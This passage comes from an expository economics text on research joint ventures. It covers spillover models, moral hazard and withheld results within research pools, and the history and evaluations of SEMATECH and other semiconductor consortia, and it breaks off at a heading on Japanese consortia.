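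Leahy and Neary (2005), in *Symmetric research joint ventures*, solved d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model for any number of firms, and one firm's research still helps each rival only if the spillover β is above 1/2. They mainly addressed Salant and Shaffer's objection that a pool would often do best to treat identical members unequally. A low-cost firm and a high-cost firm can earn more together than two firms with intermediate costs, provided the low-cost firm compensates the other. Leahy and Neary showed that this applies only when research is very effective relative to its cost. In the battery example, equal research is best at any positive spillover. They also found very few cases in which an unequal pool could be compared with a stable industry of equal, separate firms, so the standard results largely stand.

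A pool that improves on separate research can still do too little research. Suzumura (1992), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in an Oligopoly with Spillovers*, compared the research that many firms choose with what a regulator would choose if it could set research but not prices. When spillovers are large, both separate and joint research are too low. Without spillovers, joint research is still too low, but separate research may be too high because each firm spends heavily to take sales from the others. When spillovers are low, society may therefore lose nothing from some of the cuts a pool makes, but the pool will tend to cut too much. Suzumura and Yanagawa (1991), in *Cooperative and Non-Cooperative R&D in Oligopoly*, found that if firms compete by setting prices for differentiated products, more research would be worthwhile under both arrangements, whatever the spillover or the number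 of firms.

These comparisons mostly assume that the whole industry joins. In Katz's model, firms choose whether to join before they agree on terms. At least two firms always find it worthwhile to form a pool, and sometimes all of them join, for instance when outsiders learn nothing from the members and a pool of all but one firm would already do more research than separate firms. Katz concluded that industry-wide agreements tend to benefit society when competition between the products is weak, when results would leak anyway, when members can share most of what they learn, and when the work is basic research rather than product development. Firms in unrelated markets lose nothing by helping each other, whereas firms that sell identical products and undercut each other's prices until no profit remains would gain nothing from a saving that all of them had, and so would not pay for it.

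A single pool may not be the best arrangement even if every firm would join it. Kamien and Zang found that splitting an industry-wide pool into competing pools sometimes lowers prices for customers, and that when it does, exactly two pools are best. The members of each pool share results and budgets but still compete with the other pool.

Firms may also disagree about the terms because some leak more knowledge to their rivals than others do. Atallah (2005), in *Research Joint Ventures Cartelization with Asymmetric R&D Spillovers*, found that a firm that leaks little, and whose rival leaks a lot, prefers no cooperation to full sharing because it already gets most of what a pool would offer. The firms form a full pool if they leak similar amounts and no pool if the difference is moderate. If the difference is large, they coordinate budgets without sharing results, the arrangement that reduces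 research when little knowledge leaks.

Members usually keep their own research programmes alongside the joint one, and they could use the pool as an excuse to cut them. But *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models both kinds of research and finds that they reinforce each other, because information shared within the pool makes members' private research more productive. In the model with two firms, joint work makes up between 20% and 80% of all research, and this proportion rises with spillovers and with the amount of sharing.

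### Choosing among approaches

In all of these models, a firm decides only how much research to do, but battery makers, for example, also have to decide which chemistry to try. Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler (2022), in *Research Joint Ventures*, modelled two firms choosing among many possible approaches, only one of which works. When the firms work separately, both fund the cheap approaches, only one funds each approach of middling cost, and neither funds the expensive ones. If they pool their research, they fund each approach once.

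Suppose two rival firms each earn 10 now, and neither firm's results leak to the other. A firm that alone has the new electrolyte will earn 18, and if both have it, each will earn 13. A lone firm stands to gain 8 from an approach its rival is not trying, and will try it if the cost divided by the chance that it is the one that works is below 8. A pool has to give the electrolyte to both members, so it stands to gain only 3 for each, or 6 in total. It therefore tries fewer approaches than the two firms would between them and is less likely to find the electrolyte. If competition were softer and each firm earned 15 when both had the electrolyte, the pool would gain 10 and would try more approaches.

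Borrowing costs can reverse the first result. Suppose a firm working alone has used up its cash, and borrowing adds 50% to the cost of further research. Its limit falls from 8 to about 5.3. The pool doesn't pay for the same approaches twice, so its members' combined cash may cover its research. If it does, the pool doesn't need to borrow, and its limit stays at 6. It then tries approaches that neither firm would have funded alone. In this example, the pool does better whenever borrowing adds more than a third to costs and its members have enough cash.

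Such a pool increases the chance of success without spending more, and it usually spends less. Customers also gain, because the innovation is more likely and both firms will sell it. But Brunner and colleagues also found pools that are profitable only because they save money, and that make innovation less likely. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin studied a market in which firms sell identical products and compete in quantities, which Brunner and colleagues' classification typically counts as intense competition. In such a market, a pool raises the chance of a discovery only if results leak heavily or finance is expensive, so it would not help rich firms that guard their results well to make a discovery.

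### What players do

Goeree and Hinloopen tested the four arrangements in an experiment with economics students in Amsterdam. Pairs of students chose their research spending, saw each other's choices, and then chose how much to sell. Students in the two arrangements with joint budgets could discuss their spending first, and any agreement they reached was binding.

| Arrangement | Research per firm in theory | Research per firm by students |
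|---|---|---|
| No sharing, separate budgets | 18.4 | 13.3 |
| No sharing, joint budgets | 3.5 | 11.6 |
| Full sharing, separate budgets | 1.8 | 6.9 |
| Full sharing, joint budgets | 9.2 | 18.4 |

The students did the least research when they shared results without agreeing on budgets, as the theory predicts, but they cut it by half rather than the predicted nine-tenths. Agreeing on budgets while sharing results raised research more than predicted. The result was similar at a summer school attended mostly by Dutch officials, many from the competition and telecoms regulators. Participants there also invested significantly more once they could set budgets together.

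Theory predicts a large fall in research when firms set budgets jointly without sharing, but this fall barely appeared in the classroom. It did appear in a laboratory experiment by Suetens (2005), summarised by Goeree and Hinloopen, in which coordination lowered research when nothing leaked and raised it when everything did. The direction of the effects therefore has some support from real players, but the models seem to exaggerate their size, at least for people who meet face to face and play only a few rounds. Classroom partners also couldn't promise one amount of research and do another, as they could in any real pool, because assistants collected the decision sheets while both partners were still sitting together.

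## Hidden effort and withheld results inside a pool

The fourth premise is that real members of a pool will do what they agreed to do and report what they find. A contract can specify how many engineers each battery maker assigns to the electrolyte, but not how hard they think about it.

### Effort that nobody can invoice

Economists use the term "moral hazard in teams" for the temptation to slack when members share an output but can't see one another's effort. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) is the standard analysis. Suppose each of four battery makers puts effort e into a joint project. The effort costs the firm e²/2 and adds Ve to the project's value, which the four share equally.

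The marginal cost of effort is e, and its marginal value to the four firms together is V, so the efficient effort is V. The firm making the effort receives only a quarter of that value, so it chooses V/4. Each firm would also choose V/4 without a pool if its results reached all four firms, so a pool that cannot observe effort has the same free-riding among its members.

For example, let V be 4. If all four firms choose an effort of 4, the project is worth 64, and each firm receives 16 at a cost of 8, for a net gain of 8. If one firm cuts its effort to 1, the project's value falls to 52. That firm's net gain rises to 12.5, while each of the others gains 5. If all four cut their effort to 1, each gains 3.5, and the pool loses more than half of the possible surplus.

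Splitting costs equally would solve this, as in the earlier examples, but firms can only split costs that they can bill to one another, which include salaries and equipment but not an engineer's attention.

Changing the shares doesn't help either. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmstrom's article, gives the proof. If the project's value falls by a dollar, nobody knows who slacked, so each of the four members has to lose a full dollar to have the right incentive. Their losses would total four dollars, but they have only one dollar less to share.

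The members can escape this by agreeing to give up money. With V at 4, each could receive 15 if the project reaches a value of 64 and nothing if it falls short. A member that slacks would then lose 15 to save at most 8. Holmstrom concluded that such a team needs an outsider to run a scheme that does not pay out everything the team produces.

A scheme that makes members forfeit money when they miss a target would be hard to apply to research. Members who narrowly missed the target would want to keep their results, and an outsider who kept the forfeited money would profit from the pool's failure. Good research also fails through bad luck. In *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, Rasmusen (1987) found that the scheme does not generally produce efficient effort when members dislike risk.

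### Procrastination

Bonatti and Hörner (2011), in *Collaborating*, extended the problem to a project that may be impossible. Partners cannot see one another's effort and become more pessimistic as time passes without success. An earlier version, Hörner and Bonatti (2009), suggested research joint ventures as an application.

Suppose that a success ends the project and is worth w = 10 to each member. A year of full-time work by one team costs c = 0.5 and, if the idea is good, produces successes at a rate of λ = 0.2. The discount rate is r = 0.1, and p is the probability that the idea is good. If the other members have the equivalent of K full-time teams at work, a member is indifferent between working now and working slightly later when

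pλKc = r(pλw − c)

The left side is what a member saves by waiting, since it never has to pay for its own work if its partners succeed first. The right side is the interest it loses by postponing work worth more than it costs. When every member follows the same plan, this condition determines how much work each one does.

| Belief that the idea is good | Effort of each of two members | Total, in full-time teams | Effort of each of four members | Total, in full-time teams |
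|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 2.00 | 33% | 1.33 |
| 0.40 | 75% | 1.50 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 33% | 0.67 | 11% | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | none | 0 | none | 0 |

Four members together do less work than two. If no success occurs, two members starting from even odds take 3.2 years to reach a belief of 0.30, and four take 4.9 years. Four teams working full time would reach 0.30 in 1.1 years, and would do best to continue until their belief fell to about 0.06. These figures fit Bonatti and Hörner's general findings that effort declines but never quite stops, and that the delay grows with the number of partners.

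They also found that deadlines help but that better monitoring may not. A deadline limits how long members can postpone their work, but it sometimes ends a project that is still worth pursuing. Monitoring can backfire because partners who see a member slacking know that fewer attempts have failed than if everyone had worked. They therefore stay more hopeful about the idea and do more of the work later, which rewards the member that slacked. Monitoring is useful only if it comes with a penalty for slacking.

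### Rewarding the firm that succeeds

Holmstrom's problem arises when a contract can depend only on the team's total output. In research it is sometimes clear who made the discovery, and *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (Wu, 2024) found that this can be enough to restore efficient effort even when nobody can observe that effort.

The four battery makers in the bandit model each earn 1 a year from existing batteries and would each earn 2 a year from a good electrolyte. Under Wu's rule, a discovery should leave the other firms exactly as well off as before. Each of those three therefore keeps 1 a year and pays 1 to the discoverer, which ends up with 5. Because a rival's success neither helps nor harms a firm, no firm has a reason to wait for a rival to succeed or to race against it. Each firm will keep experimenting until its belief that the electrolyte is good falls to 0.10, as a pool would.

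If the firms keep equal shares of 2, they do too little research, stopping at 0.25. If the winner takes all 8, they do too much, continuing to about 0.06, because each fears losing what it already earns.

Wu's rule is still hard to apply in a pool. The members have to know who made the breakthrough, which is unlikely if the electrolyte combines one firm's solvent with another's salt. Where this is unclear, Wu shows that paying each member according to its effort at the time of the breakthrough also works, but then someone has to measure effort. Neither contract works if some members are better at research than others, though members may differ in how many researchers they have. The model also leaves out partial results. In a real pool, a prize of 5 against 1 would give a firm that was halfway to a discovery a strong reason to hide its progress.

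### Keeping a success quiet

A member may also hide a success to keep its partners working. Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014), in *Delay and Deadlines*, modelled two partners who can each produce breakthroughs for a joint project, the first of which adds the most value. Far from the deadline, both make little effort and announce any success at once. Close to the deadline, a partner without a breakthrough works as hard as it can, while one with a breakthrough hides it in the hope that the other will add a second.

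The secrecy delays the project, but each partner works harder when it can't see whether the other has succeeded. With a well-chosen deadline, this makes the partners better off than they would be under automatic disclosure. If the deadline is too short, they may do better by making successes public.

A December 2025 paper by Renault, Solan and Vieille reaches a similar result for ideas that may not work. It has the same title as the 2015 paper by Heidhues, Rady and Strack, *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*. In its model, two firms take turns choosing whether to run a trial. Each sees whether the other runs one, but not how it turns out.

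If one battery maker keeps testing the electrolyte, its rival can't tell whether that firm has had a success or is persisting without one. The rival is therefore more optimistic than it would be if it could see the failures. A firm may run another trial partly to look successful, so that its rival will run one too and the firm can learn from that trial.

For example, suppose a trial costs 1 and, if the idea is good, has a 20% chance of paying 10. The firms initially think the idea is as likely to be good as bad, and they discount each round by 10%. If the idea is bad, firms that see each other's results will give up after 5 failed trials in total, while their joint optimum is 7. When results are private, Renault and colleagues' formulas imply between 7 and 14 trials in any equilibrium with plausible beliefs and no randomised choices. Such equilibria don't always exist, but whenever they do,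 the number of trials on a bad idea is at most two below the joint optimum and at most double it.

Making members report every result immediately could reduce research, because it brings back the free-riding that secrecy had offset. A pool that enforces disclosure therefore has to enforce effort too. Heidhues and colleagues found that firms can instead reach the joint optimum by postponing some of their disclosures, provided they can talk to each other freely and are optimistic enough at the start.

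### Keeping a dead end quiet

Competitors have a different motive for hiding failures. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, a 2013 working paper published in a journal in 2016) models two firms racing to develop a drug. Each starts on a risky line of research that leads either to a valuable drug or to a dead end. There is also a safe line with a smaller but certain prize. Only the first firm to succeed on a line is paid. Everyone sees a success because the winner patents it, but neither firm sees when the other reaches a dead end.

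A firm that reaches a dead end quietly switches to the safe line of research, where it has no competition while its rival wastes work on the hopeless one. A firm may also abandon a good line because, after hearing nothing for years, it starts to suspect that its rival has found a dead end there.

Akcigit and Liu chose values to resemble the pharmaceutical industry, with a 17% chance that the risky line is good and one firm about 2.5 times as fast as the other. After 36 months without news, the slower firm puts that chance at about 6% and gives up.

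| | Firms keep dead ends secret | Firms share everything |
|---|---|---|
| Research time per successful risky drug, both firms together | 14.9 years | 11 years |
| Research cost per successful risky drug | $499 million | $382 million |
| Average time the slower firm wastes on a known dead end | 9.6 months | 0 |
| Average time the faster firm wastes on a known dead end | 11.4 months | 0 |

Secrecy reduces the firms' joint value by 12% even when the safe line offers a profit of only one dollar. The loss is this large mostly because of an assumption that disclosure brings a firm no benefit, so any gain from secrecy, however small, is enough to make it withhold results. In the one-dollar case, paying the slower firm 50 cents and the faster firm 20 cents for reporting a dead end would be enough to make them disclose it. If the safe line offers a profit of $10 million, the payments rise to $4.7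 million and $1.8 million and recover about $22 million of value.

Under this scheme, the rival pays through a mediator. The firms can't easily trade the information directly, because a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. Akcigit and Liu don't present the scheme as practical, since the right payments depend on details of the model. They also assume that a firm can prove it has reached a dead end. A firm can use data to show that a compound is toxic, but it is harder to prove that a whole approach is hopeless. A firm paid for failures might therefore report one without having tried hard, or report one to steer a rival away from something promising.

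In this model, firms keep dead ends secret only because they also compete on the safe line. A pool that covers only the risky line leaves that motive in place. Including the safe line would remove the motive, but the pool would then control more of its members' research.

### Holding back know-how and good researchers

Members can also withhold what they knew before they joined. The founders of the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an American consortium formed in 1982, were at first reluctant to send their best researchers to its laboratory. Bhattacharya, Glazer and Sappington (1991), in *Licensing and the Sharing of Knowledge in Research Joint Ventures*, suggest that the founders may have feared giving away more expertise than they received.

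They model which payments would persuade the best-informed firm to share. Firms first disclose as much of their know-how as they like, and can conceal knowledge but not overstate it. Each firm then works separately and unobserved on the same innovation. The firm that disclosed the most is the leader. It can use its own innovation freely, while a follower that succeeds pays the leader a licence fee.

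Suppose two battery makers are pursuing an innovation worth 100. A firm with the leader's know-how can buy a chance P of success for 100P², and the other firm has no chance of success without that know-how. If the leader keeps its know-how secret, it chooses a chance of 1/2 and expects a net gain of 25.

If the leader shares everything, the two firms' joint gain is highest, at 33.3, when each chooses a 1/3 chance of success. A licence fee of 33.3 gives both firms the incentive to do so. A second success adds nothing to the first, so each firm's success is useful only when the other fails, which happens two-thirds of the time. The fee matches this by leaving the follower with two-thirds of the 100. But the follower's expected gain is then 11.1 and the leader's is 22.2, which is less than the 25 the leader could have by keeping quiet.

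An entry fee solves this, because both firms are better off sharing if the follower pays between 2.8 and 11.1 before it starts work. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that combining an entry fee with a licence fee produces full disclosure and efficient effort whenever the leader can also limit how many firms take part. Licence fees are enough on their own if success is likely or there are many firms, but they can fail when superior knowledge is rare and valuable, and therefore most important to share.

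The scheme needs an impartial overseer to certify the leader. It also lets one firm charge its competitors a fee to do research, and sometimes exclude them, and Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that this raises antitrust concerns. Firms' knowledge is often complementary, so there may be no single leader to pay.

Members may withhold results to keep them from outsiders rather than from one another. In Atallah's model, sharing a result within the pool makes it more likely to leak to firms that haven't joined. If sharing costs nothing, firms generally share everything or nothing, and a pool that covers more of the industry is more likely to share.

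### Absorptive capacity

Even a full report is of little use to a firm that can't understand it. A firm's ability to recognise, understand and apply outside knowledge is called its absorptive capacity, an idea that Atallah traces to Cohen and Levinthal's 1989 work. Firms build this capacity largely by doing research. A battery maker with no electrochemists could receive every file on the new electrolyte and still be unable to make it, because its staff wouldn't know which impurities matter or what a normal test result looks like.

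This makes free-riding more expensive. Suppose again that a trial costs 6 and its result is worth 7 to each of two firms, but that using the result requires a research group costing 2. The firm that runs the trial already has this group, and the 6 includes its cost. The firm that waits now gains 5 instead of 7, so its advantage over the firm that runs the trial, which gains 1, falls from 6 to 4. Atallah also cites a study by Adams, which found that laboratories in four American industries spent more on learning when there was more outside knowledge to learn from.

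Members' own laboratories are not simply duplication, because members that close them to save money may lack the expertise to use the research they have jointly paid for. The need for this expertise also makes cheating harder to detect, since a partner that shares nothing useful can blame the recipient for not understanding what it received.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it improves | What members can still hide | Main cost |
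|---|---|---|---|
| Central laboratory | Turns much of the effort into bills that members can split | Know-how and good researchers kept at home | Members may lose the ability to use the results |
| Milestone audits | Reduce delay | Successes held back until the deadline | Auditors see trade secrets, and slow but promising work may end |
| Payment by contribution | Rewards effort and disclosure | Partial results | Disputes over credit, and fees that may exclude rivals |
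| Staff exchange | Passes on skills that are hard to write down | Projects that visitors never see | Visitors may learn commercial plans |
| Neutral intermediary | Lets firms report without exposing themselves to rivals | Anything they don't submit | Combined findings lose useful detail |

A central laboratory does the most to prevent members from withholding effort, because its staff work for the pool and the pool owns their results from the start. It does much less to get members to share what they already know. SEMATECH's members, for example, guarded their manufacturing processes. A central laboratory works best if members also keep some researchers of their own and rotate them through it, which makes it more expensive than a simple count of avoided duplicate trials would suggest.

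Audits are most useful when they confirm that trials took place and trigger the next payment. Sharing every interim result with all members is riskier. *Uncertainty-driven cooperation* (Cetemen, Hwang and Kaya, 2020) found that limiting a team's access to feedback can make its members work harder. An auditor could therefore verify results as they come in but release them to members only on a fixed schedule.

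A pool can pay its members by contribution without measuring those contributions exactly. *How to share it out* (2017) shows that even a noisy ranking of members' efforts can restore good incentives in a team that divides everything it produces. A panel of engineers could probably rank four firms' contributions more reliably than it could price them. But a ranking makes members compete for places, so a firm that helps a partner might end up ranked below that partner.

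Staff exchange is the only one of these remedies that directly builds absorptive capacity. However, firms may send their weaker researchers, which was the problem at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. Swapping researchers of similar seniority, for long enough that a weak one would be noticed, should help. But the longer they stay, the more they learn about their host's other business.

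A neutral intermediary is best suited to sharing the results of failed experiments, because a rival can use the warning without knowing who failed. Established bodies in nuclear power and aviation collect reports this way, and some drug companies go further by running computations on one another's data without revealing it. An intermediary can check the reports it receives, but it can't easily tell a firm that had no failures from one that didn't report them. It therefore needs either a way to reward reports or independent evidence that a trial took place, such as an order for materials or a safety filing.

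## Semiconductor consortia and what they changed

Chip makers have tried most of these remedies since the 1970s, including a central laboratory, long exchanges of staff and anonymous comparisons of factory data. They have had good reason to share research costs. According to figures cited in *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), American semiconductor firms spent 12.3% of their sales on research in 1989, compared with 3.1% for American industry as a whole.

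### From the VLSI project to SEMATECH

Japan's Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI) project ran from 1976 to 1980. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) reports that the Japanese government feared its computer industry would not survive once the market opened to foreign competition. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba lent researchers to a joint laboratory, which worked on shared problems such as how to draw finer circuits. The companies' own laboratories did the work closer to products and received most of the money. *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan* (Sakakibara) puts the budget at 130 billion yen ($591 million), of which the government paid 22%, though it dates the project to 1975–85.

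By the mid-1980s, Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips, and many people gave the project much of the credit. American computer and chip companies had already responded in 1982 by forming the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). It worked mainly on long-range computing research, and each member paid only for the programmes it chose. Congress relaxed antitrust law for joint research in 1984, and firms had registered more than 575 consortia by the end of 1995.

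The American industry's main weakness was manufacturing, which MCC did not address. American factories got 80–90% of their wafers, the thin silicon discs on which chips are made, through production successfully, while Japanese factories got 98% through, according to a speaker in the National Academies' *Panel 1*. In 1987, a Defense Department advisory board warned that the industry's decline could threaten national security.

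That year, 14 American firms, including IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH, short for Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology, in Austin, Texas. The Defense Department contributed up to $100 million a year, about half of the budget. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A firm with sales of $20 million would have paid 5% of them, and one with sales of $5 billion only 0.3%. Small firms such as Cypress Semiconductor complained that they could not afford the fee or spare their best engineers for a year or more.

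SEMATECH admitted only American-owned firms. Its by-laws barred it from selling chips and left members free to run their own research. About 220 of its 400 technical staff were on loan from members for 6 to 30 months.

### Why SEMATECH turned to suppliers

SEMATECH originally planned to develop manufacturing processes in its own factory and pass them on to its members. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) described a first phase in which the consortium would make two kinds of memory chip at factory scale, with later phases moving to finer circuits.

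This plan required competitors to share what they knew about making chips, which they were reluctant to do. A chip maker's process determines how many working chips it gets from each wafer, and therefore its costs. According to Ham and colleagues, this reluctance was the main reason that SEMATECH began in its second year to concentrate on helping American suppliers build better manufacturing equipment. It budgeted less than $30 million for projects with equipment makers in 1989 and about $130 million, out of a total of $233 million, in 1991.

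Members could agree on this work more easily because they all bought equipment and none gained from weak suppliers. But the equipment makers also competed with one another and feared their secrets would leak. SEMATECH therefore moved most equipment projects to the suppliers' sites and generally let the suppliers own the resulting intellectual property.

Helping suppliers also made it harder to keep the benefits within the consortium. At first, a supplier that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Non-members and suppliers objected, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991. Members kept the right to buy first, which gave them a six-to-nine-month lead. SEMATECH also dropped a rule that had reserved its own findings for members for two years.

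LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that the consortium had abandoned its original aim of developing advanced manufacturing processes and was instead giving money to equipment companies. The shift toward supporting equipment companies had let most members cooperate, but it also made membership less valuable to some of them.

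Supporting suppliers was also risky. SEMATECH put $75 million into GCA, an American maker of the machines that project circuit patterns onto wafers, and the company closed anyway. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls this perhaps the consortium's biggest failure.

Members still shared some manufacturing information. In "blind benchmarking", each firm submitted about 50 measures of its factories' performance and could recognise only its own figures in the results. One member discovered that it paid the most for electricity and used this to negotiate a lower price. By the early 1990s, SEMATECH was also holding more than 200 meetings a year on common manufacturing problems. Unlike the founders of MCC, many members sent SEMATECH their most talented engineers. CSIS credits this partly to persuasion by SEMATECH's first two chief executives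 and partly to members' wish to get full value from their fees. Some of these engineers promoted their employers' pet projects, so SEMATECH set up an investment council to control spending.

### Commitment or sharing

Irwin and Klenow considered two explanations of what SEMATECH did for its members. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members promise to pay for research that each would otherwise have skipped because much of the benefit would go to rivals, so their total research spending, including SEMATECH fees, should rise. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stop paying separately for the same research, so that total should fall.

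Irwin and Klenow used financial records for 71 American firms from 1970 to 1993, which gave them 689 annual observations. Only six of Sematech's 14 founders were in this sample. IBM and Motorola, for example, were left out because the data covered only firms whose main business was semiconductors. Irwin and Klenow also looked at profits and productivity, using slightly different sets of firms.

| Average | Before 1988 | From 1988 |
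|---|---|---|
| Members' research spending, share of sales | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Non-members' research spending, share of sales | 7.4% | 11.3% |
| Members' gross return on sales | 23.7% | 30.6% |
| Non-members' gross return on sales | 15.6% | 18.6% |
| Members' yearly growth in output per worker | 9.6% | 13.1% |
| Non-members' yearly growth in output per worker | 9.2% | 8.9% |

Members' research spending rose after they joined, but non-members' rose much more. Some of the difference could come from new firms that spent heavily on research and had few sales. Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each firm with its own past, allowing for its age, its research spending in the previous year and changes that affected the whole industry. They estimated that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. Taking 1.4 points as typical, they calculated that SEMATECH reduced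 its members' research spending by about $300 million a year, or 9% of the research spending of all firms in the sample.

Such a fall can mean that the consortium succeeded. Suppose 14 firms of equal size each pay 1% of their sales into a pool, and the government matches their payments. The pool then does research worth 28% of one firm's sales, and all 14 can use it. If each dollar the pool spends replaces θ dollars of a member's own research, the member can cut its own programme by 28θ% of sales and still know as much as before. After paying its 1% fee, it saves (28θ − 1)% of sales.

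A saving of 1.4% requires a θ of only about 0.09, which means each dollar spent at SEMATECH would have replaced 9 cents of research at each member, or $1.20 across all 14. The gain in efficiency is modest, and most of the members' saving would have come from taxpayers. Without the matching money, they would have saved only 0.2% of sales.

Irwin and Klenow concluded that the evidence favoured sharing, and that sharing does not justify a subsidy because firms already have an incentive to save money together. They asked the 14 current and former members about their spending, and five replied. Three said SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

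The other results are less informative. Membership was associated with a return on sales 5 to 7 percentage points higher, several times the estimated saving on research, so something else was probably helping members too. Productivity varied too much from year to year to show any effect. The results therefore don't show whether members spent less on research because they became more efficient or because they shared results and free-rode on one another, as in the models of competition discussed earlier. Only evidence on what members learned could distinguish between these explanations.

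### The re-examination

Flamm and Wang re-examined the original data in *SEMATECH Revisited*, a study published by the National Academies, and found serious mistakes. Irwin and Klenow had swapped their results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. They had also misplaced a decimal point, so that an effect of −0.01 percentage points appeared as −1.04. Twelve of the 71 firms in the data did not make or design semiconductors.

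Flamm and Wang then estimated the effect of membership on research spending using several groups of firms. The table shows their estimates in percentage points of sales, both with all firms weighted equally and with larger firms given more weight.

| Firms compared | All firms count equally | Larger firms count for more |
|---|---|---|
| Original 71 firms | −0.01 | −1.53 |
| Chip makers with a broad range of products | −0.21 | −1.29 |
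| Broad and specialised chip makers | −0.68 | −1.52 |
| Broad and specialised chip makers, with more firms and data to 1998 | −3.96 | −2.25 |

Every estimate is negative, but none in the first column is clearly different from zero. In the second column, every estimate is clearly different from zero except the one for broad chip makers alone. A method that avoids a known bias in such comparisons gave results too imprecise to settle the question. Flamm and Wang concluded that SEMATECH seems to have reduced its members' research spending somewhat, and that their model did not fit the data well.

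They also disputed what a reduction would show. A joint budget can lower spending when spillovers are small, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, so a fall does not rule out commitment. Sharing also does not always reduce spending. Suppose two battery makers must each spend 6 on preliminary tests and then 4 on developing their own product. Each product would earn 9, less than the total cost of 10, so neither firm starts. If they share the tests, each pays 3 plus 4 and gains 2. Their combined research spending rises from nothing to 14 through cost sharing alone, without any knowledge leaking.

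The savings from sharing could also attract new firms, whose research would offset some of the cuts by existing ones. Flamm and Wang therefore thought it a mistake to infer SEMATECH's purpose, or whether it deserved a subsidy, from the change in its members' spending. Their reasoning is sound, though the original finding of lower spending still holds in a weaker form.

### Returns to members and the case against the subsidy

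In 1996, Link, Teece and Finan instead estimated members' private rate of return on a sample of SEMATECH projects completed by April 1993. This gets closer to what the research was worth than comparing budgets does. But Flamm and Wang point out that Link, Teece and Finan did not estimate the return to society or the effect on members' own research. A high private return would show that members had reason to pay for the completed projects, but it would not be enough to justify public funding.

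Intel's own estimate has the same limitation. By 1992, the company believed that better yields and more efficient production had saved it $200–300 million in return for investments of about $17 million a year. If it had invested that much for five years, the savings would have been two to four times its investment.

A 1996 doctoral thesis by Horrigan, summarised by Flamm and Wang, examined how share prices responded to SEMATECH's technical announcements. The announcements raised the value of members that used their own chips in their products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but did little for members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel and Texas Instruments. This is what one would expect if competition passed much of the benefit on to chip buyers, since a firm that uses its own chips keeps that benefit. Some non-members' shares also seemed to rise, which suggests that the results spread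 beyond the consortium.

The GAO's *Federal Research*, a 1992 review by Congress's auditors, concluded from SEMATECH's experience that such a consortium could improve an industry's technology while protecting public money. But the auditors weren't sure anyone could repeat the success elsewhere. Critics thought the public money was unnecessary. In *No Thanks For Sharing*, an article in the American libertarian magazine Reason, Klenow called SEMATECH "not worth the government money put into it."

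Federal funding ended in fiscal 1996 by agreement between SEMATECH and the government, according to Flamm and Wang. CSIS dates the loss of support to 1993, but Irwin and Klenow record that Congress renewed the funding that year. After the subsidy ended, members paid more than they had while it lasted. Flamm and Wang consider this the only certain evidence that many members found the consortium worthwhile. It also suggests that an established consortium could survive without public money, but does not show whether rivals would have founded one without a subsidy.

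### Why the industry's recovery proves little

In 1988, American chip makers had 43% of the world market and Japanese ones had 46%. By 1994, the American share was 48% and the Japanese share 36%. SEMATECH's supporters often cite this reversal, but other changes happened at the same time:

- The dollar fell sharply, which made American chips cheaper abroad.
- A 1986 trade agreement stopped Japanese firms from selling chips at unfairly low prices and required Japan to open its own market.
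- Memory chips, in which Japanese firms were strong, became less important than microprocessors.

The timing also weakens the case that SEMATECH caused the recovery. The American industry's profits began to recover in 1988, only a year after SEMATECH was founded and before its research could have had much effect. CSIS reports that better equipment cut the Japanese lead in manufacturing yields from 50% in 1985 to 9% in 1991, but SEMATECH did not exist for the first two of those years.

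Comparing members with non-members removes the influence of changes that affected every firm equally, such as the exchange rate, but it also removes any benefit SEMATECH gave the whole industry. A consortium that improved equipment for everyone could have helped the recovery a great deal without producing any difference between members and non-members. CSIS attributes the recovery to a combination of joint research, trade policy and firms' own investment, and considers it pointless to ask which mattered most. But that is the main question for anyone deciding whether to fund another consortium, and the available studies don't resolve it.

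### The move to larger wafers

The clearest sign of free-riding in the chip industry comes from changes in wafer size. Larger wafers hold more chips, but they require new machines throughout the factory. Intel led the move from 100 to 150 millimetres, and IBM led the next, to 200. Each bought or made test wafers, subsidised suppliers' development of new machines and guaranteed orders for them.

According to Ham and colleagues, representatives of both companies said that leading had cost them more than they gained from having the machines first. Intel took two years longer than it expected to reach full production, while other firms could wait until the machines worked. Observers expected suppliers' development costs for the next step, to 300-millimetre wafers, to exceed $10 billion, about ten times the cost of the previous change, and no company was willing to lead alone.

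Thirteen firms from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan formed a subsidiary of SEMATECH in late 1995, and ten Japanese firms formed a parallel consortium, Selete, in early 1996. Both relied entirely on members' money. They were the first groups of chip makers to agree on technical standards before a change in wafer size began. Factories had used ten different systems for carrying 200-millimetre wafers, but the consortia would accept only two for the new size.

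Early plans for the SEMATECH subsidiary included a budget of up to $100 million a year, but prospective members chose an 18-month project that cost each of them about $2 million. The project tested suppliers' machines but did not pay to develop them. The chip makers solved the problem of who should go first partly by leaving suppliers to bear most of the cost.

SEMATECH became International SEMATECH in 1999, with eight American and five foreign members. CSIS says that foreign firms only partly made up for the lost federal money, and that the consortium paid less attention to the needs of American industry after they joined. A research college in Albany, New York, eventually absorbed the consortium.

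### Evidence from many Japanese consortia

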